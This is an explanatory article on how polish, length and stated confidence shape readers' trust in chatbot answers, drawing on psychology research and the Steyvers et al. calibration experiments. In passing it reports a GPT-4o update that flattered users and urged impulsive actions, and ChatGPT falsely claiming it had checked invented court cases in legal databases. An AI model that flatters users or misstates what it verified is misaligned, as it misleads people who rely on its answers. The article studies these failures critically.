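# How polish, length and a confident tone make chatbot answers seem expert

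## What it means to trust an answer the right amount

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini write complete, well-organised prose whether or not their answers are correct. People often ask a chatbot a question because they do not know the answer, so they cannot tell from the content whether the reply is correct. They can see how smoothly it reads, how long it is and how sure it sounds. Researchers in psychology and human-computer interaction have measured how much readers treat these features as signs that an answer is right, and whether wording that admits doubt helps them judge better.

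KFF (2026), an American health research organisation, surveyed 1,343 US adults in February and March 2026 and found that 32% had used an AI tool for health information or advice in the past year. Of those who had asked about their physical health, 58% followed up with a doctor. In a later poll, KFF found that most people who use AI or social media for health information are confident they can tell true information from false.

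It is not obvious how readers could tell how much to trust an answer. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne asked participants which non-primate animals were the first to show that they recognise themselves in a mirror. Some participants saw a chatbot give the correct answer, bottlenose dolphins, and others saw it give a wrong one, Asian elephants. Someone who has never read about the mirror experiments cannot work out which answer is right by thinking harder about the sentence, so they fall back on cues, which are features of the text that a reader uses to judge whether it is right.

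Chatbot answers often gesture at evidence beyond the text, but they seldom hand it over. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed 368,644 recorded exchanges in which a user replied to an answer that could in principle be checked. In 31.9% of them the chatbot invoked research, experts or some other authority, and in 1.33% it gave a written web address. (The records may have lost some links that users saw on screen.)

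A reader trusts a chatbot's answer the right amount when they believe it as strongly as its chance of being right warrants and act accordingly. Studies of trust measure several different things, and it is easy to mistake a result about one for a result about another.

### Perceived accuracy, liking, trust and reliance

Perceived accuracy is how likely a reader thinks an answer is to be correct. Experimenters usually ask for it as a percentage for each answer, so they can compare it with actual accuracy, the share of answers that are correct. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) call perceived accuracy "human confidence" in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, a set of experiments run from the University of California, Irvine.

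Liking an answer is different from trusting it, because a reader can enjoy an answer, or prefer it to another, without forming any view about whether it is true. Among people who had used AI for physical health advice, KFF found that 92% were at least somewhat satisfied with the quality of the responses, while 69% trusted AI tools a great deal or a fair amount to provide reliable health information. At least 23% were therefore satisfied with answers from a source they did not much trust.

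Liking matters here because developers train chatbots towards answers that human raters prefer, which is called preference training. In the usual procedure, which *Large Language Models* (2026) describes, raters compare answers to the same request. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers raters would prefer. The chatbot's model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot's model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A newer method, direct preference optimisation, trains the chatbot's model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a reward model.

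Developers also use rewards that do not depend on anybody's taste. *Relax* (2026) describes training in which a program runs tests on the model's code or checks its mathematics. A program can check few answers about a rash or a tenancy agreement, so training on such questions still relies heavily on human preference. A rater who cannot check an answer is in the same position as the reader at home, and whatever impressed the rater feeds into the training. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) collects earlier findings that human ratings, and the models that imitate them, reward features that nobody asked the raters to judge, such as agreement with the user.

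*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a training reward. The small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company released it because of the positive signals. Within days OpenAI was withdrawing the update, because the model had begun to flatter people, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions. The episode concerns flattery more than factual error, but it shows a measure of user approval rising while the behaviour the company cared about got worse.

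Trust is an attitude towards the system as a whole. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of experiments on how people use AI advice, distinguishes it from reliance, which is something people do. Researchers measure trust by questionnaire. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), for instance, participants rated statements such as "I can trust the system" and "The system is dependable" from 1 to 7. A single score covers all the system's answers, both right and wrong. That is why *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to measure competent AI use, warns that a high or low trust score cannot by itself establish good judgment.

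Reliance means acting on a chatbot's answer or agreeing with it, and people can rely more on a source they trust less. Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) trusted AI less than human experts as a source of knowledge, but relied on it more because social barriers kept them from the experts. Interviews can't establish how common this is, but a questionnaire about trust would have given the wrong idea of what these students did.

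Records of conversations have the opposite weakness, because they show how people replied to an answer but not whether they believed it. Biswas and Lin found that users questioned or disputed 28.7% of the checkable answers they replied to, and carried on after the rest. (A language model sorted the replies. A person who reviewed 200 replies of each kind agreed with 89% of those it had marked as questioning and 92% of those it had marked as disputing.) Someone who carried on may have believed the answer, looked it up in another window, or stopped caring.

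### Relying too much and too little

Appropriate reliance means accepting answers when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong. Overreliance is accepting wrong answers, and underreliance is rejecting right ones. Researchers have paid more attention to overreliance. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 measured overreliance and 8 measured underreliance, so at least five measured only the former. Researchers who measure only overreliance cannot tell whether a reader has become more discerning or has started to reject everything.

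Yazan and colleagues measured both trusting answers too much and trusting them too little. They showed 199 participants six questions, each with a chatbot's answer, and deliberately made three of the answers wrong. Participants could consult any other source, but they still made both kinds of error. Some checked every answer, and others never saw a reason to check any. Their reliance depended mostly on attitudes they arrived with, such as prior trust in chatbots, and much less on the properties of the answers. Because half the answers were wrong, the experiment doesn't show how often people make these errors in ordinary use. It is better evidence that being able to check an answer does not by itself produce appropriate reliance.

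Agreeing with a chatbot is not quite the same as relying on it, because, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out, the person may already have held that view. Most experimenters therefore ask for the participant's own answer before showing the chatbot's, and some then count only the cases in which the two differ. This works well when people already have opinions. A reader who has no idea which animals recognise themselves in mirrors has no answer to switch from, so it is more informative to ask that reader how likely the chatbot's answer seems.

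### Calibration and discrimination

Once readers have rated their confidence in each answer as a percentage, researchers can judge those ratings in two ways. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the share of answers that are correct. If a reader is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers they rate at 70% are right. Discrimination is the ability to give correct answers higher confidence than incorrect ones.

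The common measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. The researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving each bin a weight in proportion to the number of answers in it:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\text{conf}_m - \text{acc}_m\bigr|$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers, $M$ the number of bins and $n_m$ the number of answers in bin $m$, while $\text{conf}_m$ and $\text{acc}_m$ are the average confidence and accuracy in that bin. A perfect ECE is zero. The formula uses only the size of each gap, so a large ECE can come from too much confidence, too little, or a mixture.

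For discrimination, researchers use the area under the curve, or AUC. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) offers a helpful way to picture it. Draw one correct answer and one incorrect answer at random, and bet that the correct one has the higher confidence. AUC is how often the bet wins:

$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{N_{\text{right}}\,N_{\text{wrong}}}\sum_{i}\sum_{j} s(C_i, C_j)$$

The sum runs over every pairing of a right answer $i$ with a wrong answer $j$, and $C$ is the confidence in each. The score $s$ is 1 if the right answer has the higher confidence, 0 if it has the lower, and ½ if the two are equal. (Steyvers and colleagues print a formula that counts only wins. Taken literally, it would give an AUC of 0 to a reader whose confidence never varies. Counting ties as half gives that reader 0.5, the same as chance.) An AUC of 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence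 than every wrong one.

Reader A sees ten chatbot answers, six of them right, and is impressed enough to give each one a 90% chance of being right. All ten fall in a single bin with confidence 0.9 and accuracy 0.6, so the ECE is 0.30. Every pairing of a right answer with a wrong one is a tie, so the AUC is 0.5.

Reader B is more selective, giving 80% to six answers, five right and one wrong, and 30% to the other four, one right and three wrong. Accuracy in the 80% bin is 5/6, or about 0.833, so the gap is 0.033. Accuracy in the 30% bin is 0.25, so the gap is 0.05. Weighting each gap by its bin's share of the answers gives 0.6 × 0.033 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.04. For the AUC, there are 6 × 4 = 24 pairings of a right answer with a wrong one. The right answer has the higher rating in 15 of them, and the wrong answer has the higher rating in one. The other eight are ties, five at 80% and three at 30%,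 and each counts as half, adding 4. The total is 19 out of 24, or about 0.79.

If both readers accept any answer they rate above 50%, reader A accepts all ten, including the four wrong ones. Reader B accepts five right answers and one wrong one, and rejects three wrong answers and one right one. Reader B has therefore overrelied once and underrelied once, while reader A has overrelied four times.

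Someone might try to help reader A by sternly reminding them that chatbots make mistakes. If the reminder affects every answer equally, reader A's 90% drops to the same lower figure for all of them.

| Reader | ECE | AUC | Right answers accepted (of 6) | Wrong answers accepted (of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 90% for every answer | 0.30 | 0.50 | 6 | 4 |
| A, lowered to 60% | 0 | 0.50 | 6 | 4 |
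| A, lowered to 45% | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| B, 80% or 30% | 0.04 | 0.79 | 5 | 1 |

With ratings of 60%, reader A is perfectly calibrated, better than reader B, but still accepts all four wrong answers. With ratings of 45%, reader A has half the original ECE and no longer overrelies on the chatbot, but now rejects six right answers. The AUC has not changed, because subtracting the same amount from every rating does not change their order. The problem remains as chatbots improve. If a chatbot is right 95 times in 100, a reader who always says 95% has an ECE of zero and accepts all five errors.

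*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested something like the stern reminder. It randomly assigned 500 people to see either a standard one-line disclaimer or one of four sets of cards explaining the risks of using chatbots for health information. The cards lowered trust by 0.45 of a standard deviation, a moderate effect. They did not make people more confident about deciding when to rely on a chatbot, although participants who knew more about AI did gain some confidence. The study measured how sure people felt about those decisions but not whether the decisions were right, so it has no AUC. Still, the pattern is what one would expect from a message about chatbots in general, which contains no information about any particular answer.

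*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) expresses this distinction as two losses, both measured against an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and uses it perfectly. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss comes from following it on the wrong occasions.

Suppose the ten answers are to yes-or-no questions and the reader's own hunch always contradicts the chatbot, so that rejecting a wrong answer means getting the question right. An ideal decision-maker who could sort the answers into reader B's two groups would accept six, reject four and score eight. Reader A accepts everything and scores six, and the two missing points are reliance loss. A third reader also accepts six answers, the ideal number, but picks them by drawing lots. On average, this reader gets 3.6 questions right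 by accepting and 1.6 by rejecting. The total of 5.2 is worse than reader A's, and the whole shortfall of 2.8 from the ideal is discrimination loss. A general warning can change how many answers a reader accepts, but to accept better ones, the reader needs some cue that differs between right and wrong answers.

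## Why people take fluency, length and confidence as signs of knowledge

Readers judge a chatbot's answer by cues they learned over years of judging other people. Well before chatbots existed, psychologists studied how ease of reading, length and confidence affect belief, mostly in experiments with students.

### Ease of reading

Processing fluency is the ease with which a person takes in information. It first drew attention in studies of repetition. In a 1977 experiment described by Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, people rated forty statements for truth and later rated a second set of forty, which included twenty from the first. They judged the repeated statements more likely to be true than the new ones. Repetition makes a statement easier to process, and people seem to take that ease as a sign of truth. But they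 might also remember hearing the statement before and count that as confirmation.

In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) tested ease of reading without repetition by varying the colour of the text. They showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen, some in easily read blue or red and others in green, yellow or light blue, which are harder to read against white. Students judged the easier statements true more often than chance would predict, and the harder ones about as often as chance. The effect was small, about 0.13 of a standard deviation, compared with about 0.49 typically for repetition.

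Wording can have the same effect as colour. In another experiment that Reber and Unkelbach review, people found rhyming aphorisms truer than versions without the rhyme, such as "Birds of a feather flock conjointly". *Truthiness, the illusory truth effect, and the role of need for cognition* found some evidence, across five experiments, that people who enjoy effortful thought may be more swayed by repetition when judging whether a statement is true, perhaps because thinking about the statement makes it easier to process next time.

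Complicated wording can make a writer seem less intelligent. Oppenheimer (2006), in *Consequences of Erudite Vernacular Utilized Irrespective of Necessity*, polled 110 Stanford undergraduates, and 86.4% admitted using complicated language to make an essay seem more valid or intelligent. Five experiments then tested whether this works. For the third, Oppenheimer searched 25 sociology dissertation abstracts for the one with the highest proportion of words of nine letters or more, and simplified it by replacing those words with short ones from a thesaurus. Eighty-five students each read one version and rated the author's intelligence from 1 to 7. The average was 4.80 for the simplified text and 4.26 for the original.

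Fluency seems to be at least part of the reason, because a hard-to-read font had a similar effect. Among 51 students, the author of an admissions essay scored 4.50 when the essay was in Times New Roman and 4.04 when it was in an awkward italic. The evidence is thin, though. The samples were small, all the participants came from one selective university, and several of the results sit at the edge of statistical significance. (In the first experiment, which made admissions essays wordier, the printed test statistic implies a p-value of about 0.09, although the article gives it as below 0.05.)

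In Oppenheimer's last experiment, 27 students read an essay printed either normally or by a printer that was low on toner. This time, students rated the author as more intelligent when the text was harder to read (5.0 against 4.0). Oppenheimer suggests that they could see why the page was hard to read, knew the author wasn't to blame, and overcorrected. If that is right, people can discount fluency when they know that something irrelevant has caused it. A chatbot's smooth prose also has an irrelevant cause, but that cause is less obvious on the page than low toner.

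### Length

Length can impress people even when the extra material is poor. The best-known demonstration is Petty and Cacioppo's *The Effects of Involvement on Responses to Argument Quantity and Quality* (1984), in which students read arguments for introducing a comprehensive exam at their university. Some read three strong arguments, for example that the exam would earn the university the highest rating from an accrediting board. Others read nine specious ones, for example that testing graduate students but not undergraduates was like racial discrimination. The researchers also told some students that the exam would start the next year, and others that it would start in ten years. *"Top 10" reasons* (Weaver, Hock and Garcia, 2014) reports that the three strong arguments were more persuasive when the exam was a year away, and the nine specious ones when it was ten years away.

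*Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Priesler, 1985) cites the result as support for a rule of thumb by which people agree more with longer messages. People can apply this rule without weighing the arguments.

Other experiments suggest the effect is less dependable. In *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, Chaiken (1980) gave people either six arguments or two. The number made no difference to people with little at stake, who relied on how likeable the speaker was. *Relationship between Involvement in an Issue and Number of Arguments* compared nine arguments of moderate quality with three and found no significant main effect. Tormala and Petty (2007) still consider it well established that a larger amount of persuasive information persuades people more, up to some reasonable limit.

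Padding can also make a message less persuasive. Weaver and colleagues showed 34 smokers either a real list of ten reasons to quit or only the two most serious reasons from it. On a scale from 1 to 7, the smokers' inclination to quit averaged 5.36 after two reasons and 3.90 after ten. When the researchers asked another 34 people which list they would use in a campaign, 88% chose the longer one. Weaver and colleagues think readers average the strength of the reasons, so a mild one, such as better-smelling clothes, dilutes a strong one, such as a lower risk of heart attack.

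Even when a lot depends on the answer, people who ask a chatbot about something they don't understand often can't rank its reasons the way a smoker can tell that a heart attack is worse than smelly clothes. *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) treats ability as a separate condition from motivation. Someone who badly wants to judge a message well but lacks the knowledge may have to fall back on simple cues. A worried patient who knows no medicine may therefore rely on such cues, much as the students did when they read about an exam ten years away.

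### Confidence

The confidence heuristic is the habit of taking a speaker's confidence as a sign of knowledge. Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive Evaluation of Likelihood Judgment Producers*, asked people to compare two hypothetical financial advisers who estimated how likely various stocks were to rise. People tended to prefer the adviser who gave more extreme probabilities, and thought that adviser more knowledgeable, even though the adviser was badly overconfident. An adviser is overconfident if, for example, they say a stock has a 95% chance of rising when 70% would be accurate.

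People's preference for confident speakers can reverse once they catch one in a mistake. In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility*, Tenney and colleagues (2007) ran two experiments in which people judged witnesses. Confident witnesses were more believable at first. But when people learned of an error in the testimony, it hurt a witness's credibility more if the witness had been sure of the mistaken point, and the less confident witness could end up more credible.

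This is a sensible way to treat a witness. If a witness is sure of everything and turns out to be wrong about something, their confidence is weak evidence that they are right. But a witness who was unsure about the point they got wrong has given the listener more reason to believe the claims they were sure of. The listener can only draw these conclusions after finding out about the error.

### When a cue is worth using

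A cue is informative if it is commoner among right answers than among wrong ones. Bayes' theorem gives the exact amount by which it should change a reader's mind:

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid\text{cue})}{P(\text{wrong}\mid\text{cue})}=\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(\text{cue}\mid\text{right})}{P(\text{cue}\mid\text{wrong})}$$

The left side is the odds that an answer with the cue is right. The first fraction on the right is the odds before the reader notices the cue, and the second is how often the cue appears in right answers divided by how often it appears in wrong ones. If the second fraction is 1, the cue doesn't change the odds.

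Suppose people on an advice forum give 100 answers, 80 of them right, and those who know the subject tend to write better about it. Sixty of the 80 right answers are polished, but only 5 of the 20 wrong ones are. Polish is then three times as common among right answers (75%) as among wrong ones (25%), and a polished answer has about a 92% chance of being right, compared with 80% for all answers. Now suppose a chatbot also gets 80 out of 100 answers right, but 95% of its right answers and 95% of its wrong ones are polished. A polished answer from the chatbot has the same 80% chance of being right as any of its other answers.

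| Source (invented figures) | Right answers that are polished | Wrong answers that are polished | Chance that a polished answer is right | Chance that a rough answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People on a forum | 60 of 80 | 5 of 20 | 92% | 57% |
| Chatbot | 76 of 80 | 19 of 20 | 80% | 80% |

A reader who has learned on the forum to trust polished answers will think each chatbot answer has a 92% chance of being right, when in fact 80% are right. The reader can't use polish to tell which 20 in every 100 are wrong.

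Reber and Unkelbach defend fluency as a guide to truth using a different test. They ask whether a person who relies on it will be right more than half the time, and conclude that this is so as long as most of the statements the person has met are true. In their example, 90% of the statements a person has heard before are true, and the person calls 60% of all the statements true, which is close to what they found in an experiment. The person is then right 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of the time.

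However, their calculation assumes that hearing a false statement makes it just as fluent as hearing a true one. If so, fluency doesn't help people tell which of the statements they have heard are true. The 58% comes entirely from the high share of true statements, and someone who believed every statement would be right 90% of the time.

A cue can also fail their test and still be very informative. One of their reviewers imagined the whole range of possible statements, with only one in a thousand true. A true statement has a one in three chance of being fluent and a false one has a chance of one in a thousand. A fluent statement is then true only about a quarter of the time, so believing it would usually be a mistake, but its fluency has raised its chance of being true about 250-fold. (Reber and Unkelbach reply that they are concerned only with statements a person has actually encountered.)

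They also give reasons to think true statements really are more fluent than false ones. There is one correct figure for the height of the Great Pyramid and any number of wrong ones, so people should come across the correct figure more often than any particular wrong one. True statements also fit together, and people process coherent material more easily. If these arguments hold, fluency passes the stricter test too, at least where people mostly say what they believe.

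People have further reason to trust these cues in one another because producing them takes effort or puts a reputation at risk. Someone who knows no tenancy law will find it hard to write a clear page about it. Giving nine decent reasons for something is harder than giving three, and most people run out. Confidence is easier to fake, but people who are often sure and wrong risk losing clients or friends, as Tenney's witnesses lost credibility. Some people still bluff, so the cues were never perfect, but they were useful as long as people who knew a subject could produce them more easily than people who didn't.

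### Why the cues may weaken with a language model

In *On trusting chatbots*, the philosopher Magnus (2025) distinguishes being proficient in the language of physics from being able to contribute to physics, as two kinds of expertise. They usually go together, because people tend to pick up some physics while learning to talk like a physicist, so readers can take the style as some evidence of the knowledge. Magnus argues that chatbots break this link, because training on expert prose teaches them the style directly.

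A longer answer also takes a chatbot less extra effort than it takes a person. A chatbot can add six more reasons in seconds, while a person might need an afternoon of research to find one. Researchers have to measure whether a particular model's longer answers are more often correct.

A confident tone is a weaker sign of knowledge in a chatbot than in a person, because the chatbot faces no penalty for being wrong. In 2023 a judge fined two lawyers who had cited court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. As Magnus recounts, one of them had asked the chatbot whether the cases were real, and it had replied that it had double-checked them in legal databases, which it could not access. A junior colleague who said this would have risked their job. ChatGPT would have answered the next person's legal question in the same assured tone.

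Developers have reputations to protect, and a chatbot that is often wrong will lose customers. This pushes them to improve its average accuracy, but only weakly to make its confidence match how likely it is to be right. Training can penalize confident errors more precisely, but only when a program or a rater catches them.

Magnus goes further and claims that a chatbot has no model of the world at all, so how confident or timid it sounds is independent of what it is claiming. This claim is now less convincing, because the examples come mostly from an early version of ChatGPT and many chatbots can now look things up. Whether models hedge more on the answers they get wrong also has to be tested, and the result could differ between models. The argument about style only requires that a model write about as well when it is wrong as when it is right.

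### What users could learn from feedback

If polish is a poor guide to a chatbot's accuracy, users might learn to stop relying on it. There is good laboratory evidence that people can learn in this way. In a 2007 experiment by Unkelbach, which Reber and Unkelbach describe, participants first saw statements whose truth was already known, such as "A day has 24 h." and "Aluminum is heavier than gold." For one group, the true statements were always in easily readable colours and the false ones in faint colours. For another group, this was reversed. Participants then judged obscure statements, such as one about how cactuses reproduce. The first group judged the easily readable ones truer, as people usually do, but the second group judged the faint ones truer.

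The lesson also carried over to a different kind of fluency. People who had learned through colour that easy reading meant falsehood became more doubtful of repeated statements. Reber and Unkelbach compare this to reading murder mysteries, where an experienced reader knows that the obvious suspect is never guilty. People can evidently keep one rule for detective stories and another for the newspaper, so they could in principle keep a separate rule for chatbots.

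Unkelbach's participants had a reliable indication of which statements were true, which chatbot users mostly lack. Someone who follows a chatbot's bad recipe finds out when they eat the meal, but someone who gets a wrong answer about a drug interaction or the causes of the First World War may never find out.

The errors that users do notice are also a biased sample. When Magnus asked ChatGPT about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, it said the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. This is clearly wrong from the name alone. Most readers would have missed the error in an equally false answer that named only people called James, Rudner and Douglas. If a chatbot makes ten errors in a hundred answers and a user notices only the two most obvious, the chatbot will seem to be right 98% of the time, and its errors will seem easy to spot.

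Testing a chatbot on a familiar subject gives users better feedback, but good answers there may not mean it is reliable on other subjects. Magnus explains that the test works with people because, if a human source is right about everything we can check, it would be an odd coincidence for their knowledge to run out exactly where ours does. Magnus found, however, that ChatGPT's answers about a well-known argument in the philosophy of science could be pretty good, while its answers about the closely related but obscure James-Rudner-Douglas thesis were often terrible. A user who checked the first and trusted the second would have been misled. This is one example from a model that is now several generations old, but the general worry doesn't depend on it, because people can only test chatbots on subjects they already know, which may not be the ones they need help with.

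People can forget which statements they were told are false. In a 1992 study that Reber and Unkelbach discuss, participants heard statements read by a man and by a woman, and the researchers told them that everything one of the two said was false. Later they were still more likely to judge those statements true than statements they had never heard. They had apparently forgotten who said what, but the statements felt familiar.

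Unkelbach's second group could learn to distrust statements that were easy to read because, in their training, those statements were always the false ones. If a chatbot's right and wrong answers are equally polished, feedback can't teach users to tell them apart by their polish, even if users find out whether every answer was right.

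## Measuring the gap between perceived and actual accuracy

If a chatbot writes as smoothly when it is wrong as when it is right, readers should struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this difficulty in experiments published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* and announced in January 2025 (UC Irvine, 2025). They recruited 301 people in the United States, who each read 40 answers from a language model and estimated the chance that each one was right. The researchers also extracted the probability that the model had assigned to each answer, to check whether these probabilities held information about the model's mistakes that readers didn't receive.

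GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model behind the first version of ChatGPT, and Google's PaLM2 answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions that runs from high-school to professional level. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, answered trivia questions in a couple of words. (The article mostly calls this model GPT-4o, but its methods section names the mini version.)

### How the researchers obtained the two kinds of confidence

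A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. For the multiple-choice questions, the researchers ended the prompt at the point where the letter of the answer had to follow, and read off the probabilities of A, B, C and D. They took the letter with the highest probability as the model's answer and rescaled the four figures to add up to 1:

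$$\text{model confidence}=\frac{P(\text{chosen letter})}{P(\text{A})+P(\text{B})+P(\text{C})+P(\text{D})}$$

Suppose the model puts a probability of 0.44 on C, 0.36 on the other three letters combined, and 0.20 on tokens that are not answers. Model confidence in C is then 0.44 / 0.80 = 0.55.

Trivia questions have no list of options, so the researchers let the model write an answer and then asked it whether that answer was true or false. They measured the model's confidence as the probability of "true" divided by the combined probability of "true" and "false".

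The researchers then showed the model its own answer and asked it to explain why it had chosen that answer. Participants saw the question and the explanation but not the probability, and rated the chance that the answer was right. Those with multiple-choice questions then chose their own answer, using the explanation and anything they already knew. Those with trivia questions only gave the rating, because the researchers did not want them to look up the answers.

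### How readers rated ordinary explanations

In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' default explanations. The table gives the ECE, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, and the AUC, which is the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one.

| Model | Readers | ECE of model confidence | ECE of readers' ratings | AUC of model confidence | AUC of readers' ratings |
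|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 41 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM2 | 39 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini | 42 | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.781 | 0.593 |

Steyvers and colleagues call the difference in ECE between model and reader confidence the calibration gap, and the difference in AUC the discrimination gap. In pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the model's confidence was higher for the right answer about three times in four. Readers' confidence was higher for the right answer about six times in ten, compared with five in ten by chance.

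Readers thought the models were much more accurate on the multiple-choice questions than they were. In *The Calibration Gap between Model and Human Confidence in Large Language Models*, the first version of the work, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) report that readers' average confidence in the answers was 77% for GPT-3.5 and 75% for PaLM2. The models got only 55% and 50% of the questions right. Much of the overestimate came from answers that readers rated very highly but that were far less reliable than those ratings implied.

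The article also reports an overconfidence error, which counts only the bins where readers were overconfident and multiplies each gap by the bin's average confidence. This can't enlarge a gap, because confidence never exceeds 1. For GPT-3.5, the overconfidence error was 0.220 and the ECE was 0.264, so overconfidence accounted for at least 83% of readers' calibration error. The same calculation gives at least 79% for PaLM2 and at least 51% for GPT-4o mini.

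On the trivia questions, readers of GPT-4o mini's explanations were almost as well calibrated as the model, with a calibration gap of only 0.024, but their discrimination gap was the largest of the three. Measuring only calibration would have made these readers' judgments look nearly as good as the model's.

One of GPT-3.5's explanations illustrates the kind of error readers missed. The question asked which of four chemical compounds had the wrong name, and the model picked the one labelled iron(III) nitrate. It explained that the correct name is iron(III) nitrate, not iron(II) nitrate, and gave an accurate enough account of what the Roman numeral means. The option already read iron(III) nitrate, so readers could spot the error without knowing any chemistry by looking back at the question. That check is easy to skip when the explanation sounds like a textbook.

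Readers who thought they knew the subject were no better at judging the accuracy of answers. Steyvers and colleagues asked people what score they would expect on each topic and compared those who expected more than 50% with those who expected less. With GPT-3.5, the AUC was 0.600 for the first group and 0.579 for the second, too close to count as evidence that the groups differed, and their calibration errors were almost identical.

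Steyvers and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why explanations sounded so sure though the model's probabilities were often low. Preference training may be responsible, since raters tend to like long, detailed explanations. Or, once a model has committed to an answer, the most probable continuation may be text that supports it. The experiment can't distinguish between these. Its prompt probably made the problem worse, because it asked the model to defend an answer and didn't invite it to mention doubts.

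### Changing the stated certainty and the length

The second experiment, with 179 new participants, varied the certainty and length of the explanations. The researchers instructed the models to mention that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and combined each level of certainty with three lengths, for nine kinds of explanation.

One physics question asked what a moving cart and a stationary cart have in common immediately after they collide and stick together. GPT-3.5 correctly chose A, velocity. The bare version for readers was one sentence, "I am not sure that the answer is [A]", or the same sentence with "somewhat sure" or "sure". The short version added a brief reason, and the long version was a full paragraph on momentum. The bare statements had a median length of 9 words. Short explanations had a median of 34 words from GPT-3.5 and 24 from both PaLM2 and GPT-4o mini, while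 long ones had a median of 115 words from GPT-3.5, 64 from PaLM2 and 95 from GPT-4o mini.

Readers' confidence depended strongly on how certain the explanations sounded. In the earlier version of the work, average confidence fell from 77% with GPT-3.5's default explanations to 52% with its "not sure" explanations, and from 75% to 48% with PaLM2's. In the final version, confidence rose at each step from "not sure" to "somewhat sure" to "sure" with all three models. The Bayes factor was above 100 for every step, meaning the data were more than 100 times as probable if an effect existed as if it did not.

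Readers were also more confident in short explanations than in bare statements (Bayes factor above 100), and more confident in long explanations than in short ones (Bayes factor of 25, with the three models pooled). The longer explanations didn't help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements, and the Bayes factor of 0.23 means the data were about four times more probable if length made no difference.

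The effect of going from short to long explanations is the less certain of the two. In the first version, which had fewer participants, Steyvers and colleagues found no general effect of length for GPT-3.5, and for PaLM2 they found one only when the wording was "not sure". The experiment also can't show whether people respond to the number of words or the number of reasons, because longer explanations contained more of both.

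People were worse at telling right answers from wrong ones here than with the default explanations, where their AUC was about 0.59. This is probably because the researchers spread the three wordings evenly over the questions, whether or not the model was right. Readers who took "I am not sure" seriously were following a random signal, which pulled their ratings away from any real clues they had. The instructions also changed more than the tone. One of the "not sure" explanations of the cart question argues about A, then names D as the correct answer.

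### Matching the wording to model confidence

If readers pay this much attention to stated certainty, it would help to make it informative. Steyvers and colleagues propose a rule with two thresholds, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, where $p$ is model confidence:

$$\text{wording}=\begin{cases}\text{“I am not sure”} & \text{if } p\le\theta_1\\ \text{“I am somewhat sure”} & \text{if } \theta_1<p\le\theta_2\\ \text{“I am sure”} & \text{if } p>\theta_2\end{cases}$$

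The researchers simulated a chatbot that follows this rule using ratings they already had, rather than building one and testing it on people. For GPT-3.5 the thresholds were 0.65 and 0.75, so an answer with a model confidence of 0.46 should come with "I am not sure". For that question, they kept the ratings from participants who had seen that wording and discarded those from participants who had seen "somewhat sure" or "sure". Each question appeared about equally often in each wording, so applying this filter to every question should leave roughly a third of the 7,160 ratings.

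| Model | Thresholds | Readers' ECE, default | Readers' ECE, matched | Readers' AUC, default | Readers' AUC, matched | Share of discrimination gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.65, 0.75 | 0.264 | 0.150 | 0.589 | 0.694 | 65% |
| PaLM2 | 0.50, 0.70 | 0.291 | 0.225 | 0.602 | 0.652 | 35% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.50, 0.60 | 0.165 | 0.111 | 0.593 | 0.689 | 51% |

Both gaps narrowed for every model. Readers of GPT-4o mini's answers ended up better calibrated than the model's own confidence (0.111 against 0.141), because model confidence was somewhat low on these questions.

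The figures are probably a little too favorable, because the researchers picked the thresholds that gave the best combination of AUC and ECE on the same ratings they then reported. Averaged over every pair of thresholds they tried, GPT-3.5's readers had an AUC of 0.649 and an ECE of 0.203. That is still better than with default explanations, but only 52% of the pairs gave at least moderate evidence of a better AUC. A third experiment with 81 people is more reassuring. The models rewrote their default explanations to sound more or less certain, which produced less formulaic wording, and after the same filtering the AUC was 0.678 for GPT-3.5 and 0.689 for PaLM2.

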